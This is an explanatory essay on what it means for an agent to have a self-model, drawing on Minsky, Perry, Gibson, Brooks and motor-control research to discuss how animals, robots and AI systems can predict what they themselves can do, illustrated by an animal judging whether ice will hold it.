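# Self-models: what it means for an agent to model itself, and how that helps it predict what it can do

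## What is a self-model?

A self-model is something inside an agent that the agent can use to answer questions about itself, including questions about actions it has never taken. The agent may be a person, another animal, a robot or a computer program. For example, an animal at the edge of a frozen lake might see the ice break under large animals and hold under small ones. If the watching animal has some grasp of its own weight, it can predict whether the ice will break under it too, without stepping onto the ice. This example comes from a comment in *Self awareness*, an online discussion of why people treat self-awareness as profound.

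### What makes something a model

In his 1965 paper *Matter, Mind and Models*, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, defined an object A* as a model of an object A, for an observer B, to the extent that B can use A* to answer questions about A.

The relation is between a model, the thing it models, and a user. The same street map is a good model of a town for a walker who wants the way to the station, but hardly a model at all for an engineer who wants to know where the water mains run. Saying that the map shares the town's essential features doesn't remove the user, because which features are essential depends on what the user wants to know. Minsky thought that definitions without the user end up circular or vague for this reason.

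Minsky began with a test for knowledge. A creature knows something about the world if it can answer a question about an experiment without performing the experiment. An animal can find out whether ice will hold it by standing on the ice. If it can tell while still on the bank, the answer presumably came from something inside the animal that stands in for the ice and for the animal's own bulk. So an observer can infer a model from the questions a creature can answer, without first locating the model in the brain. This is useful because Minsky didn't expect anyone to find a clean line in an intelligent machine between the parts that hold knowledge and the parts that merely encode questions and decode answers. One right answer could be luck. On his account, a good model gives answers that agree on the whole with what actually happens, over the questions that matter to its user.

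The idea of internal models is older than this definition. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that thinking works by running small models of outside events. In his account, the thinker translates an event into symbols, works from those to other symbols, and translates the result back into an act or a prediction. An engineer can thus know that a bridge will bear a train without building trial bridges and driving trains over them. Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine made of pulleys on levers, already did something similar. It looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations so that their sum closely follows the water level at a given place. Craik suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality "and of its own possible actions" in its head, try out alternatives there, and react to dangers before they arrive.

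Craik and Minsky define a model slightly differently. For Craik, a model is a physical system with a relation-structure similar to that of the thing it imitates, meaning that it works in the same way in the respects under consideration. *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, a later philosophical development of Craik's ideas, keeps this structural similarity and makes prediction the core function of such models. Craik's and Minsky's definitions mostly agree, since a structure that works like the original will tend to give right answers about it. They differ on very simple models. An animal's rough sense of being heavy has almost no structure to compare with anything, but the animal can use it to answer a question about the ice. That is enough for Minsky's definition, which is more convenient here because the ice example needs nothing richer.

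### Applying the definition to the agent

In a self-model, the agent is both the thing modelled (A) and the user of the model (B), and the model (A*) is part of the agent. A robot might store its own wiring diagram in memory for repair crews. The diagram is a model of the robot and is inside the robot, but if only the crews can read it, it isn't a self-model, because the robot can't use it.

*self awareness taxonomy and eval suite proposal*, a scheme for testing AI systems, lists "self-location" separately from self-knowledge and from introspection. This is because a system might learn facts about an AI with a certain name and answer questions about what that AI should do, yet never act on those facts, as if it didn't know that the name was its own. The animal at the lake could fail in the same way. If it knew the weight of "the brown one by the reeds" but didn't realize that this was itself,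 it couldn't use that weight to predict whether the ice would hold it.

Minsky used M for a man and W* for whatever lets him answer questions about the world. Because the man is part of the world, W* can include a model of himself, M*. He uses M* to answer ordinary questions about himself, such as how tall he is. To say what kind of thing he is, he has to describe M* in general terms, which requires a model of that model, M**. "Will this ice hold me?" is an ordinary question in this sense. It requires only W* for the ice and M* for his weight, so an animal could answer it without having any view about what sort of being it is.

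An answer that comes from M** describes M*, which may be crude. Minsky used this to explain why so many people believe that their mind is separate from their body. He argued that a person's M* has two loosely joined parts, one for the body as a physical object and one for goals, meanings and social life, and that people report this split when asked about their nature. Their answers are good evidence of how they model themselves, but Minsky denied that the strength of their conviction was evidence of anything else.

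M** doesn't require an endless series of further models (M*** and so on), because an inner model can be much simpler than the thing it models, and its own inner model can be empty. (Minsky also made the much stronger claim that a machine could contain a complete description of itself.) He acknowledged that he couldn't say how to tell when a question needs the higher-level model, and he thought "contained in" was too blunt a phrase for relations between parts of a program. He had been revising the paper since about 1954 and still considered it unfinished when he published it. The letters are best taken as a way to sort questions, not as names for physical parts of the brain.

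### Partial self-models

A self-model can be very small. The comment that introduced the ice example points out that an agent could model its own weight and nothing else about itself. The same comment mentions people who learn to dance and become aware of things about themselves they had never noticed. Self-modelling can grow this way, one aspect at a time, and modelling one aspect doesn't automatically give an agent a model of the others.

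In *Consciousness*, a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky (2005) stressed that a model of X helps to answer only some questions about X and may give wrong answers to most others. He borrowed an example from Drew McDermott, in which Joan is in a room and has a model of what the room contains. The model includes Joan herself, whom she represents as having a Body and a Mind. She can therefore answer yes if someone asks whether she has a mind, but she can't say where her mind is unless her model also includes a link from Mind to Head.

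Self-models therefore differ in how many questions they cover and how often they are right. An animal that underestimates its weight by half still has a self-model, but the error may lead it to walk onto ice that can't hold it.

Minsky (2005), in a draft chapter called *The Self*, argued that several partial self-models are better than a single complete one, which would soon become too complex to use. He compared this to working out why a car won't start. The driver thinks about mechanical parts if the key is stuck, electrical circuits if there is no spark, and fuel if the tank is empty, rather than consulting one theory of the whole car. Similarly, a person who is sociable among friends and anxious among strangers may need a different model of herself for each setting, and the models needn't agree.

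The partial models worth telling apart here concern the body, the agent's capacities, and its own thinking.

A model of the body covers such things as size, weight, reach and posture. One participant in *Self awareness*, a programmer, described an autopilot with a flight simulator inside it. Before the autopilot acted, it would run its commands through the simulator to check that they didn't kill the passengers. The simulator is a model of the aircraft's body, so to speak, and the programmer rated the resulting machine about as clever as a brain-damaged fruit fly. (He had never written an autopilot, and he gathered that real ones meet the simulator during development and don't generally carry it in flight.)

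A capacity is what an agent would bring about or withstand if it acted in a certain way, whether or not it ever does. It differs from a property of the body, such as weight, because it also depends on the agent's surroundings. An animal's capacity to cross a frozen lake depends partly on the ice, so it can vanish in a warm week even if the animal doesn't change. An agent might store what it can do directly, as a cat might remember that it can clear a certain wall, or it might work this out from what it knows of itself and the world. Capacities needn't be bodily. Minsky's Joan, for example, can use her self-models to guess whether she can rely on herself to carry out a plan.

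Another kind of self-model represents the agent's own thinking. In his 1965 paper, Minsky expected any highly intelligent creature to have a special model of its own problem-solving. It would have to break problems into parts and divide its effort among them, so it would need some way to represent its own goals and resources. He doubted that it could usefully merge this model with the one it uses for simple external objects. John McCarthy's 2004 slides, *What Will Self-Aware Computer Systems Be?*, list what a computer system might be aware of in itself. The list starts with battery level and available memory, which McCarthy called easy, and goes on to what the system knows and doesn't know, its purposes, and the actions it is free to choose among.

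The autopilot's self-model can cover its thinking as well as its body. The programmer suggested including the autopilot itself in the simulation, so that it would never steer into a position from which it couldn't avoid a collision. The autopilot would then predict its own future decisions along with the aircraft's motion.

Chess programs were a harder case in the same discussion. A program that searches several moves ahead works out what it would play in a position that hasn't arisen by running its own procedure to a shallower depth. The programmer counted this as a self-model. Another participant objected that the program merely runs the same algorithm on a different board, with no abstraction, and that a real self-model would represent traits such as how aggressively the program plays. Minsky's definition supports the programmer, because the program can find out what it would do in a position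 without being in it, and Minsky himself allowed that a program could use itself as its own model. But the objector has a point about how much this model covers, since such a program can predict its next move without being able to answer a question about its style.

### Consciousness, mirrors and the word "I"

People often call all of this "self-awareness", a word that has caused much confusion. One participant in *Self awareness* observed that some people use it to mean consciousness, which nobody knows how to explain, while others use it to mean having any sort of model of oneself, which many simple machines have. Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri, reporting on a workshop on self-aware computers that the US defence research agency DARPA held in April 2004, wrote that researchers were only beginning to understand what the term means.

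The roboticist Alan Winfield (2012) suggested starting with a simple case, a robot that can monitor its own battery level. He thought the robot would need something more to qualify as self-aware. It is also a borderline case under Minsky's definition. Reading the present charge is only a measurement. If the robot uses that reading to work out whether it would reach the far side of the building, it is answering a question about a trip it hasn't made. The reading is then part of a small self-model, which the robot can have without feeling anything.

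*The Pretty Hard Problem and Robot Consciousness* likewise treats self-modelling and subjective experience as separate ingredients that human-like consciousness happens to combine. Some theorists connect the two more closely. In *What makes us so certain that we're conscious?*, Michael Graziano argues that brains evolved a self-model to help them control attention, and that people believe they are conscious because this model depicts them as containing consciousness. His account concerns one particular self-model and the belief it produces, so even if it is right, it wouldn't show whether an animal with a sense of its own weight is conscious.

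The mirror test is also a poor guide to whether an animal has a concept of itself. Experimenters put a mark on an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror, and watch whether it reaches for the spot on its own body. The post that opened the *Self awareness* discussion gave reasons to distrust both passes and failures. An animal that likes to groom might pass by matching the thing in the mirror to the thing it grooms, without thinking of either as itself. Another animal might have a concept of itself but fail because it can't work out how mirrors work.

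The post made a similar argument about language. Suppose an animal could talk, and used the name "foobar" for the object that is always nearby and feels good to groom. People compiling a dictionary would readily translate "foobar" as "self". In a passage from 1897 that Minsky quotes, the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt warned against taking either the mirror or the word "I" as proof of self-consciousness, because children learn the pronoun by imitating the people around them, and do so at very different ages. The animal may well still have a self-model. If it can tell how heavy foobar is, and stays off the ice because of that, it has done everything Minsky's definition requires, whatever it calls foobar and whether or not it can find foobar in a mirror.

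In philosophy, the term "self-model" often refers to the work of Thomas Metzinger, who asks a different question. In *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, Metzinger (2008) sets out to explain the conscious experience of being someone. He holds that no selves exist, only that experience, which arises when a system's model of itself as a whole becomes part of its overall model of the world. He allows that parts of a self-model can function unconsciously, and a bare sense of one's own weight could well be one of those parts.

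## What can an agent do without a model of itself?

An agent with no self-model can still find food, steer round obstacles and pick out a gap wide enough for its body. It does much of this by reflexive interaction, which means acting on the world by reflex or direct response, with nothing inside the agent that represents the agent. ("Reflexive" here comes from "reflex". Philosophers also use the word for knowledge that refers back to the knower, which is nearly the opposite.)

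### A world with no entry for the agent

The comment that introduced the ice example, from the LessWrong forum discussion *Self awareness* (begun in February 2012), also describes an agent with no self-model. Simple movements need only reflexes. When the agent walks, it can register the surroundings as moving towards it. To this agent, hunger is a fact about the world, like cold weather, and nearness is a property of an apple. The comment gives the agent's record of a meal: "Hunger exists. There is an apple. Closer. Closer. Closer. Eating." It compares this to watching a film and thinking only about the things on the screen.

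An agent without a model of itself can still act with some intelligence. It could remember where the apple trees are and when the fruit ripens, and it could plan a route between them. Its model of the world would include the trees but not the agent.

In this scheme, "hunger exists" becomes ambiguous when a second hungry animal appears, because the agent's own hunger predicts that it will soon eat, while the other animal's hunger predicts that the apple will soon disappear. According to the comment, something similar happens with thoughts and emotions, which an agent can treat as external facts until it notices that others don't share them.

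### Why the agent can leave itself out

John Perry's *Thought without Representation* (1986) explained why this sort of omission usually does no harm. Perry imagined the Z-landers, who never travel or hear about the weather anywhere else. When a Z-lander sees rain, he thinks "it's raining" and fetches an umbrella. Rain always falls somewhere, so the truth of his thought depends on the weather in Z-land, but nothing in the thought represents Z-land. Perry called the place an unarticulated constituent of the thought. The Z-lander gets by because Z-land's weather is the only weather he deals with. If he started exchanging letters about the weather with a cousin abroad, he would have to keep track of places.

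An agent can leave itself out of its representations, just as Z-landers leave out Z-land. *Self-Consciousness in Cognitive Systems* (Beckermann, 2003) quotes a later paper in which Perry makes the point generally. If the same object always fills one place in a relation, an agent can ignore that place, "because it never changes". Suppose an apple lies half a metre away and slightly to the right. The agent can store the apple's position as a distance and an angle, (0.5 m, 8°). Both numbers are measured from the agent, but the entry contains no symbol for the agent. Similarly, "a pain in the left knee" is enough for an agent that never represents pains in anyone else's knee.

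Leaving the agent out can make acting faster and simpler. Beckermann contrasts this arrangement with SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's early AI program, which rearranged blocks in a small simulated world. SHRDLU stored the position of everything, including its own hand, in the fixed coordinates of that world. To grasp a block, it had to look up both positions and work out a path between them. Someone with a ball flying at her face would face a similar task if she represented the ball as moving from one set of coordinates to another, because she would also have to know her own coordinates and calculate whether the ball would hit her. If she instead represents the ball as about to hit her, she can duck at once.

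Beckermann allows that an entry like the apple's contains a kind of self-knowledge, since it records where the agent is relative to the apple. It still isn't a self-model, because it models the apple. The agent can even predict the result of a step toward the apple before taking it, by reducing the apple's stored distance.

Beckermann uses an imaginary system called AL to find out when an agent needs a symbol for itself. AL gives internal names to the things around it and recognizes them when they return. It then begins to predict other creatures by representing what they believe and want. AL doesn't need a name for itself to do any of this. But then it meets a creature, object-111, that wants food from AL. This want involves AL as one object among others, so AL has to represent it as something like "object-111 wants object-100 to give it food", where object-100 happens to be AL.

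At this stage "object-100" is just another label. AL can use it as "I" once entries containing it play the same role as the old entries that left AL out. "Pain in the knee" and "object-100 has a pain in the knee" must then have the same effects on what AL does. In Beckermann's example of what happens without this link, AL sees in a mirror that a bear is standing behind some creature, which AL labels object-213. The creature is AL, but the entry gives AL no reason to turn round, because only object-100 is connected to AL's bodily sensations and movements.

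Beckermann concludes that a system needs explicit reference to itself only if it lives among other systems with beliefs and wants. The frozen lake example suggests that this condition is too narrow. On Perry's principle, an agent can leave out a place in a relation only while the same thing fills it. Both large and small animals fill the blank in "the ice breaks under ...", so the watching animal can't leave it out, even if none of the others has any thoughts about the watcher. However, the animal might not need a name for itself. It could sort the others into "bigger" and "smaller", using its own size as the unstated standard, but something inside it would still have to supply that size.

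### Too heavy to lift

In *Past, Space, and Self* (1994), the philosopher John Campbell described a class of notions that he called causally indexical, such as "within reach" and "too heavy to lift". Whether a log is too heavy to lift depends on who is lifting, just as the reference of "here" depends on who is speaking. An animal grasps such a notion by reacting appropriately, for example by walking past the log and picking up a stick instead. According to Campbell, it can do this without being able to think about its own strength.

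*Thoughts about Objects, Places and Times* (1994), a commentary on Campbell's work, distinguishes two ways a creature can give causal significance to the spatial relations it represents. One is through its own engagement in the space, for example by being reliably sensitive to what those relations mean for its next perception or action. This doesn't require it to think of the things around it as physical objects, and it may treat them only as features that stay in place. The other is through a detached, reflective understanding of the same relations.

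Suppose an animal with only a practical grasp of "too heavy to lift" sees a smaller animal struggle with a log and give up. The log was too heavy for the smaller animal, but the watcher has no way to work out from this whether the log is too heavy for itself. It can assume that it is, which may be wrong, or ignore what it saw and try the log.

### Seeing what the body can do

An agent may be able to perceive what it can do without consulting a model of itself. The psychologist James Gibson coined the term "affordance", and in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979) he defined it as what the surroundings offer an animal, for good or ill. For example, a firm, level surface can support an animal of suitable weight, and a ledge at knee height can serve as a seat. Affordances depend on the animal, but Gibson held that the animal can perceive them directly, without measuring the surface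 and comparing the result with a stored description of itself.

He argued that this is possible because vision always contains information about the perceiver as well as the scene. As a person walks forward, the visible scene streams outwards from the point she is heading for, and she can reach a doorway by keeping the centre of that streaming on the doorway. She needs only this pattern to steer, so there is a reasonable version of the claim that a walker could treat the environment as the thing that moves.

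In *Perceiving Affordances*, William Warren (1984) tested whether people judge stairs relative to their own body size. He showed short and tall men images of stairs with different riser heights and asked each man whether he could climb them normally, without using his hands. The tall men accepted higher risers, but the highest riser each group accepted was about 0.88 of leg length, which matched the limit Warren had calculated from the mechanics of the leg. That is a riser of about 70 cm for an 80 cm leg and about 84 cm for a 95 cm leg.

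Warren also had men climb a moving staircase with adjustable steps while he measured their oxygen consumption. They spent the least energy for a given rise when the riser was about 0.26 of leg length, and the stairs that men judged by eye to be the most comfortable had close to this ratio. So people are sensitive to which step is easiest to climb as well as to the highest one they can climb.

Warren and Suzanne Whang (1987), in *Visual Guidance of Walking Through Apertures*, did the same for gaps. Small and large participants walked through openings of various widths while the experimenters recorded when they turned their shoulders. Both groups began to turn when the opening was narrower than about 1.3 times their shoulder width. Other participants, standing still, judged that they could walk through without turning if the opening was at least about 1.16 times their shoulder width. They apparently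 allowed less room for body sway than people do when walking.

These ratios show that people's judgements fit their bodies, but not how people make those judgements. A person who stored her leg length and shoulder width, and compared them with the measured size of each stair or gap, would produce the same ratios. Gibson's side needs a way to make the judgements without stored body measurements, and eye height provides one.

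Let *E* be the height of the eye above the floor, and suppose that the foot of a gap appears at an angle *γ* below the horizon. The distance to the gap is then *E*/tan *γ*. If the gap lies straight ahead and spans a horizontal angle *α*, its width *G* is 2(*E*/tan *γ*) tan(*α*/2). Dividing by *E* gives

*G*/*E* = 2 tan(*α*/2) / tan *γ*.

The right-hand side no longer contains eye height, so the two angles alone give the gap's width as a fraction of the viewer's eye height. The viewer doesn't need to know either length in centimetres.

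Suppose a woman's eyes are 160 cm above the floor and her shoulders are 40 cm wide. Her shoulder width is a quarter of her eye height, so a gap of 1.3 shoulder widths is 0.325 eye heights wide. She can walk through doorways sensibly if she turns her shoulders whenever the ratio of gap width to eye height, *G*/*E*, is below 0.325. A taller woman with the same proportions could use the same number.

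Warren and Whang tested this by secretly raising the floor under the gap. If the floor rises by 20 cm, the woman's eyes are only 140 cm above it. A 48 cm gap is 0.30 of her actual eye height, which is too narrow, but it is 0.34 of her eyes' height above the raised floor, so it looks wide enough. Participants did accept narrower gaps when the floor was higher, as the formula predicts.

This is good evidence that eye height sets the scale for the gap, but weaker evidence against a stored shoulder width. A person might use eye height to judge the size of the gap and then compare it with her remembered shoulder width, and the false floor would fool her in the same way.

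Even the bare threshold of 0.325 depends on a fact about the woman, the ratio of her shoulder width to her eye height. Whether the threshold counts as a very small self-model depends partly on how strictly one reads Minsky's definition, in which a model of something is whatever its user can use to answer questions about it. The threshold helps her tell whether she can get through the gap in front of her, but not whether she would fit into a barrel or whether her shoulders are wider than her brother's. In this respect, it is matched to her body more than it describes it. Insects and human infants also fit their movements to gaps and slopes, and it is similarly unclear whether they use self-models to do so.

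### Robots without a central model

*Intelligence without Representation* (1991), by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, describes a mobile robot called Allen that responded directly to its sensors. Its control system was built in layers. The lowest layer used sonar to avoid collisions, moving the robot away from nearby objects as if they repelled it and stopping it if something was directly ahead. A second layer made the robot wander by choosing a new random heading about every ten seconds, and a third made it look for distant places and head for them. Each layer connected sensors to movement, and a higher layer could override the one below it. Allen had no central map directing the layers and no description of itself. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, so a robot can look at the world again instead of consulting a copy.

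A later robot in the same style, Herbert, wandered round offices collecting drink cans. According to Brooks's *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), the part of Herbert that found cans drove the robot until the can was in front of the arm, but it sent no message to the arm. The arm's controller monitored the wheels and started to reach when they stopped turning. When something passed between the fingers, the hand closed. The arm needed only a reading from the wheels, though an observer might suppose that Herbert knew it had arrived. Herbert did not work out what it could do or what would happen if it did something else.

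In *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991) doubted that this approach could go much further. He accepted that direct responses can produce a good deal of skilled activity, but argued that they would fall short in activities that depend on predicting other agents, preparing for things beyond the reach of the senses, or seeing a situation from an objective standpoint, as when someone takes advice. For example, if a can were full of lead, Herbert would have to try to lift it to find out, and watching another robot fail wouldn't help.

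### When an animal predicts its own movements

Moving animals face a problem that seems to require some sort of self-model. When a fly turns left, the scene slides to the right across its eyes, and its eyes receive much the same signal when something else turns the scene. A fly normally turns with a turning scene, which keeps it on course in a gust of wind. If it responded this way to its own turns, it could never turn.

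Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt (1950), in *The Reafference Principle*, proposed that the nervous system keeps a copy of each movement command and uses it to cancel the signal that the movement produces in the senses, which they called reafference. Whatever is left over must come from outside. They tested the idea by twisting a fly's head half a turn on its neck and fixing it there, so that movement to the right appeared to the fly as movement to the left. Inside a stationary striped cylinder, the fly began to circle as soon as it moved. It kept circling because the expected and actual signals now had opposite signs, so comparing them enlarged the disturbance instead of removing it.

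Motor control researchers call the predicting part a forward model. It predicts the sensory or physical result of a movement command. If *x* is the current state of the body and *u* is the command, the forward model predicts a signal *f*(*x*, *u*). The animal subtracts this from the signal *s* that arrives, and the difference, *s* − *f*(*x*, *u*), is its estimate of what the outside world contributed.

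The prediction can be quite specific. In *Spatio-Temporal Prediction Modulates the Perception of Self-Produced Stimuli* (Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Chris Frith and Daniel Wolpert, 1999), people moved a robot arm with one hand while a second robot stroked the palm of their other hand with a piece of foam. They found the touch less ticklish when the foam followed their movement exactly than when the robot delayed the stroke by a fraction of a second or turned its direction away from that of the movement. So a person's own movement dulls a touch only if the touch arrives roughly when and where the movement would normally produce it.

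A forward model contains information about the agent's body, but whether the agent has a self-model depends on how it can use that information. In von Holst and Mittelstaedt's account of the fly, the prediction follows a command that the fly has sent. This mechanism distinguishes the fly's own movement from movement of the scene, but it can't predict the result of a turn that the fly isn't making. If an animal can feed a command into its forward model, hold back the movement, and act on the predicted result, it can find out what a movement would do without making it. The same forward model then works as a self-model. So finding a forward model in an animal's brain doesn't show whether the animal has a self-model.

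### Three ways to tell the agents apart

Agents with and without a self-model can both behave sensibly in familiar surroundings, so success there is little evidence that an agent has one. Their differences suggest testing an agent by changing its body, giving it evidence only about other agents, or asking it about a situation that isn't present.

Suppose an experimenter straps a wide pack to a walker who judges gaps by the threshold of 0.325 eye heights. The pack doesn't change her eye height, so she'll keep choosing gaps that fitted her before, and get stuck. After some bumps her threshold may shift. If she has a self-model that includes her width, and she knows about the pack, she can adjust before the first gap. An agent with a self-model may still fail if the model is out of date, so failure is only weak evidence that an agent lacks one. Immediate success isn't conclusive either, because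 some changes directly alter the measurement the agent relies on, as stilts do by raising eye height. Transfer from one action to another is better evidence of a self-model. If an animal that has felt its load only while climbing a bank then keeps off thin ice, it has used what it learned from climbing to judge whether the ice will hold it.

In the ice example, the animal sees only what happens to others. It may become afraid of ice after seeing it break, or follow others after seeing them cross, and neither response needs a self-model. An experimenter could test for one by letting a heavy animal and a light animal watch the same crossings, in which the ice holds small animals and breaks under large ones. If the watchers learned only that ice is dangerous, both will stay off, but if each takes its own weight into account, the light one should cross and the heavy one should refuse. Neither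 should have tried similar ice before, since memory of it could explain the difference.

The remaining test is whether an agent can judge what it can do in a situation it can't see. The formula for eye height needs two angles, which the agent can't measure if the gap is behind a closed door. A person who hears that the gap is half a metre wide can say whether she would fit. An animal can't understand a description, but it could be made to choose between two routes before it can see the gap at the end of either. It must not have tried the gap before, since otherwise it could remember that the route is blocked. Warren's stair judgements don't meet this standard, because participants could see the stairs in pictures.

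An agent may pass one of these tests and fail another, or pass a test about its weight and fail the same test about its width. The results show which questions about itself the agent can answer, and how.

### The autopilot and the chess program

In *Self awareness*, a programmer argued that self-models are common and unimpressive, using the example of an imagined autopilot with a flight simulator inside it. He believed that BigDog, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, contained a model of its own physics, and he rated it less intelligent than a cockroach. Even if the standard required an agent to develop its self-model for itself, he thought a dog could meet it by learning to balance on a rope, and that simple robots could meet it too. Someone replied that self-awareness in this sense is indeed easy, and that the real question is what an agent is aware of and how it uses that awareness.

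The rope example is doubtful because a dog could learn to lean left whenever it starts to tip right, a rule that corrects errors as they happen without predicting anything. A basic autopilot that holds its height by responding to an altimeter works similarly. The programmer's autopilot passes the test of the absent situation because it tries out commands in the simulator before sending them to the controls, so it can reject a dive it has never flown.

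The autopilot does less well when the aircraft changes. If the aircraft loses part of a wing, the simulator will keep predicting the flight of an undamaged aircraft unless something compares the predictions with the actual flight and corrects them. The autopilot as described also can't use evidence about other aircraft. If it received a report that another aircraft of the same type had stalled in a steep climb, it couldn't recognize itself as an aircraft of that type or change the simulator to match. It has a self-model, but only the engineers can revise it.

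The participants disagreed more sharply about the chess program, which predicts its own later moves by running a shallower version of its own search. The programmer said it models its opponent in much the same way, as itself playing the other side and looking ahead one turn less. He contrasted this with the usual characters in shooting games, which find the player, walk over and shoot, with no model of themselves.

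His opponent, who wanted a self-model to represent traits such as aggressiveness, replied that the position on the board, and the tree of likely moves that grows from it, are more like a body or a world than a self. Two copies of the program might predict each other perfectly, but on this view that would be almost an accident. (The programmer pointed out that the predictions wouldn't be perfect, since each copy looks less far ahead when it imagines the other.)

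The two came closer to agreeing when the programmer proposed a version of chess in which each side sees only part of the board. The program would then have private information and would have to consider what the other player knew. The programmer's opponent in the argument agreed that a program that kept track of its own state, and drew conclusions about what the other side knew of it, would be self-aware, with a very simple self. He still didn't think self-awareness was as basic as the programmer suggested.

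The tests partly support each of them. The chess program can predict what it would play in a position that isn't on the board, so it passes the test that the shooting-game character fails. It also handles some changes to itself better than the autopilot does. If an engineer changes the rule it uses to value pieces, its predictions of its own play change immediately, because it makes them by running the new rule and has no separate description of itself that could fall out of date.

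Suppose a game-playing program receives the records of a thousand games by other programs, which show that aggressive players tend to lose to a certain defence. The program may itself be aggressive and about to meet that defence. If nothing in it represents how aggressive it is, it can't tell that the records bear on its own prospects. A self-model that included this trait would let it apply the records to itself, just as a sense of its own weight lets an animal that watches others walk on ice judge whether the ice will hold it too.

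## How can a self-model predict an action the agent has never tried?

An agent can predict the outcome of an untried action if it learns from others how the outcome depends on some property, such as weight, and then applies the pattern to its own value of that property. The frozen lake is a simple case. Written out in full, the ice argument has five steps:

1. Other animals' crossings show how breaking depends on weight.
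2. The agent counts itself as a case of the same kind.
3. The agent has a value for its own weight.
4. It infers what the ice would do under that weight.
5. It acts on the inference, by crossing or by going round.

Let *L* be the greatest weight the ice will hold. If the heaviest animal to get across weighed *a* and the lightest to fall through weighed *b*, then *L* is at least *a* and less than *b*. An agent of weight *w* can expect the ice to hold if *w* is at most *a*, and to break if *w* is at least *b*. If *w* is between *a* and *b*, the agent can't tell from these crossings whether the ice will hold.

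To learn the pattern, the agent has to see animals of different weights on the ice and notice that weight determines which ones get across. If it saw only small animals and they all got across, it might conclude that ice holds everyone.

The agent's estimate of its own weight can be rough, because it only has to tell whether it is lighter than an animal that crossed the ice. It might do this by comparing its footprints in the mud with the other animal's. Without any estimate of its own weight, it could learn exactly which animals break the ice and still not know whether it would.

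The agent then has to combine its weight with the pattern while it is still on the bank. Ismael (2011), in *Précis of The Situated Self*, compares self-modelling to finding one's way with a map that has a red dot for one's own position. The model separates the world from the agent's own situation and treats that situation as "a free parameter", which the agent can vary while keeping the rest of the model the same. The agent can then work out what would happen at a weight it doesn't have yet, for instance if it picked up a load. Finally, the conclusion has to affect what the agent does, because an animal that correctly inferred that the ice would break would still drown if it followed the herd onto it.

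It is easy to overlook the need for the agent to count itself as one of the cases, because people do this without noticing.

### Following one's own trail

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), Perry describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket. He wanted to find the shopper with the torn sack and tell him he was making a mess. Each time Perry went round a tall counter the trail got thicker, but he couldn't catch up with anyone. Eventually he realized that he was the shopper, and he stopped and rearranged the sack in his cart.

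Perry had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. This belief was true, and it was about Perry, but it didn't make him look in his cart. A more detailed description, such as "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi", would have stopped him only if he also believed that it described him. Perry also imagines mirrors at the ends of the counter, in which he sees the messy shopper but, like Beckermann's imaginary system AL, doesn't recognize himself, so he speeds up.

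Perry argues that "I" is not just short for some description the speaker has in mind, because the description could be wrong. He might have forgotten that he had shaved and gone to a different store. "I am making a mess" would still be true and would still lead him to check his cart, even though "The only bearded philosopher in Safeway is making a mess" would be false.

Perry concludes that what someone believes is different from the state they are in when they believe it. Anyone can believe that Perry is making a mess. Shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" each have a belief about a different person, but they are all in the same state, which leads each to look in their own cart.

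An animal at the lake could make the same mistake if it knew how heavy "the brown one by the reeds" was but didn't know that this animal was itself.

A robot doesn't need the word "I" to act on facts about itself. In *The roots of self-awareness*, Anderson and Perlis imagine a robot called JP-B4 that is leaking oil. Its repair routine finds whichever robot is leaking and tows it to the shop, so if JP-B4 concludes "I am leaking oil", it searches for a robot named I. If an engineer makes it drive to the shop whenever the leaking robot's name is "JP-B4", the entry "JP-B4 is leaking oil" produces the right action. As with AL's "object-100", the symbol works because it is connected to the machinery that moves the robot.

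Perry (2022) says in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* that many readers misunderstood him. He had argued that a word like "I" or "now" can be essential for conveying certain information, such as why someone suddenly left for a meeting, but not that the thinker needs a corresponding word in the head, any more than his Z-landers need one for Z-land. Cappelen and Dever (2013) went further and called the entire topic an illusion, a claim that *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* quotes and rejects. The ice argument requires only that the animal's estimate of its weight affects its own decision to step out or stay put.

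### Why a general-purpose agent needs an "I"

A designer might try to avoid the problem by giving the robot a built-in description that always fits it. In *So You Think You Exist?*, Ismael and Pollock consider a robot whose goals concern "the first type 17 robot constructed". The robot can plan without an "I" if it knows how to achieve its goals and the phrase is sure to pick it out wherever it is likely to operate.

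They call this design brittle. The robot locates everything it sees relative to the body that fits the description. If it later discovers that nothing fits, perhaps because the factory's records were wrong, it loses its grounds for everything it has learned by looking. A general-purpose agent has to work in places its designer couldn't foresee, so no description is safe enough. It needs a way to refer to itself without describing itself, much as the red dot on a map marks a position without describing what is there.

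Ismael and Pollock give two reasons why such an agent has to think about itself. Its goals are often about itself, such as relieving its own hunger. It also has to judge what it can do, even if none of its goals are about itself. A robot that cared only about rescuing skaters would still have to work out whether the ice would hold it.

Another example adapted from Perry shows the limits of a description on its own. Rudolf Lingens wakes up in the Stanford library with amnesia and reads a complete biography of Rudolf Lingens, without suspecting that it is about him.

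An agent may be able to discover which body is its own. Ismael and Pollock imagine a robot that sees through cameras fixed in the corners of a room, with its electronics on the ceiling and its hands on little electric carts. It could feel its hands moving, see which hands moved the same way at the same time, and infer that it controlled those. It could do this only because it can sense its own movement and compare that with what it sees.

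(Ismael and Pollock go on to argue that "I" might not refer to anything. Whatever the merits of this view, the agent still has to know about the body that would fall into the water.)

### A machine that appears in its own data

A system can also learn facts about itself without knowing that they are about itself. *Predictions & Self-awareness*, a short LessWrong text, compares an AI whose training data includes data about itself to an animal that sees something animal-like in a mirror. On this view, an animal passes the mirror test by matching the reflection to an inborn sense of self, and an AI without such a sense would have nothing to match the data to.

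John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, imagined a machine that predicts whatever people ask it about. He argued that its world model might include a machine called the Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate predictions, but that by default it would treat that machine as one more object. He compared it to a person, who doesn't learn how brains work just by having one.

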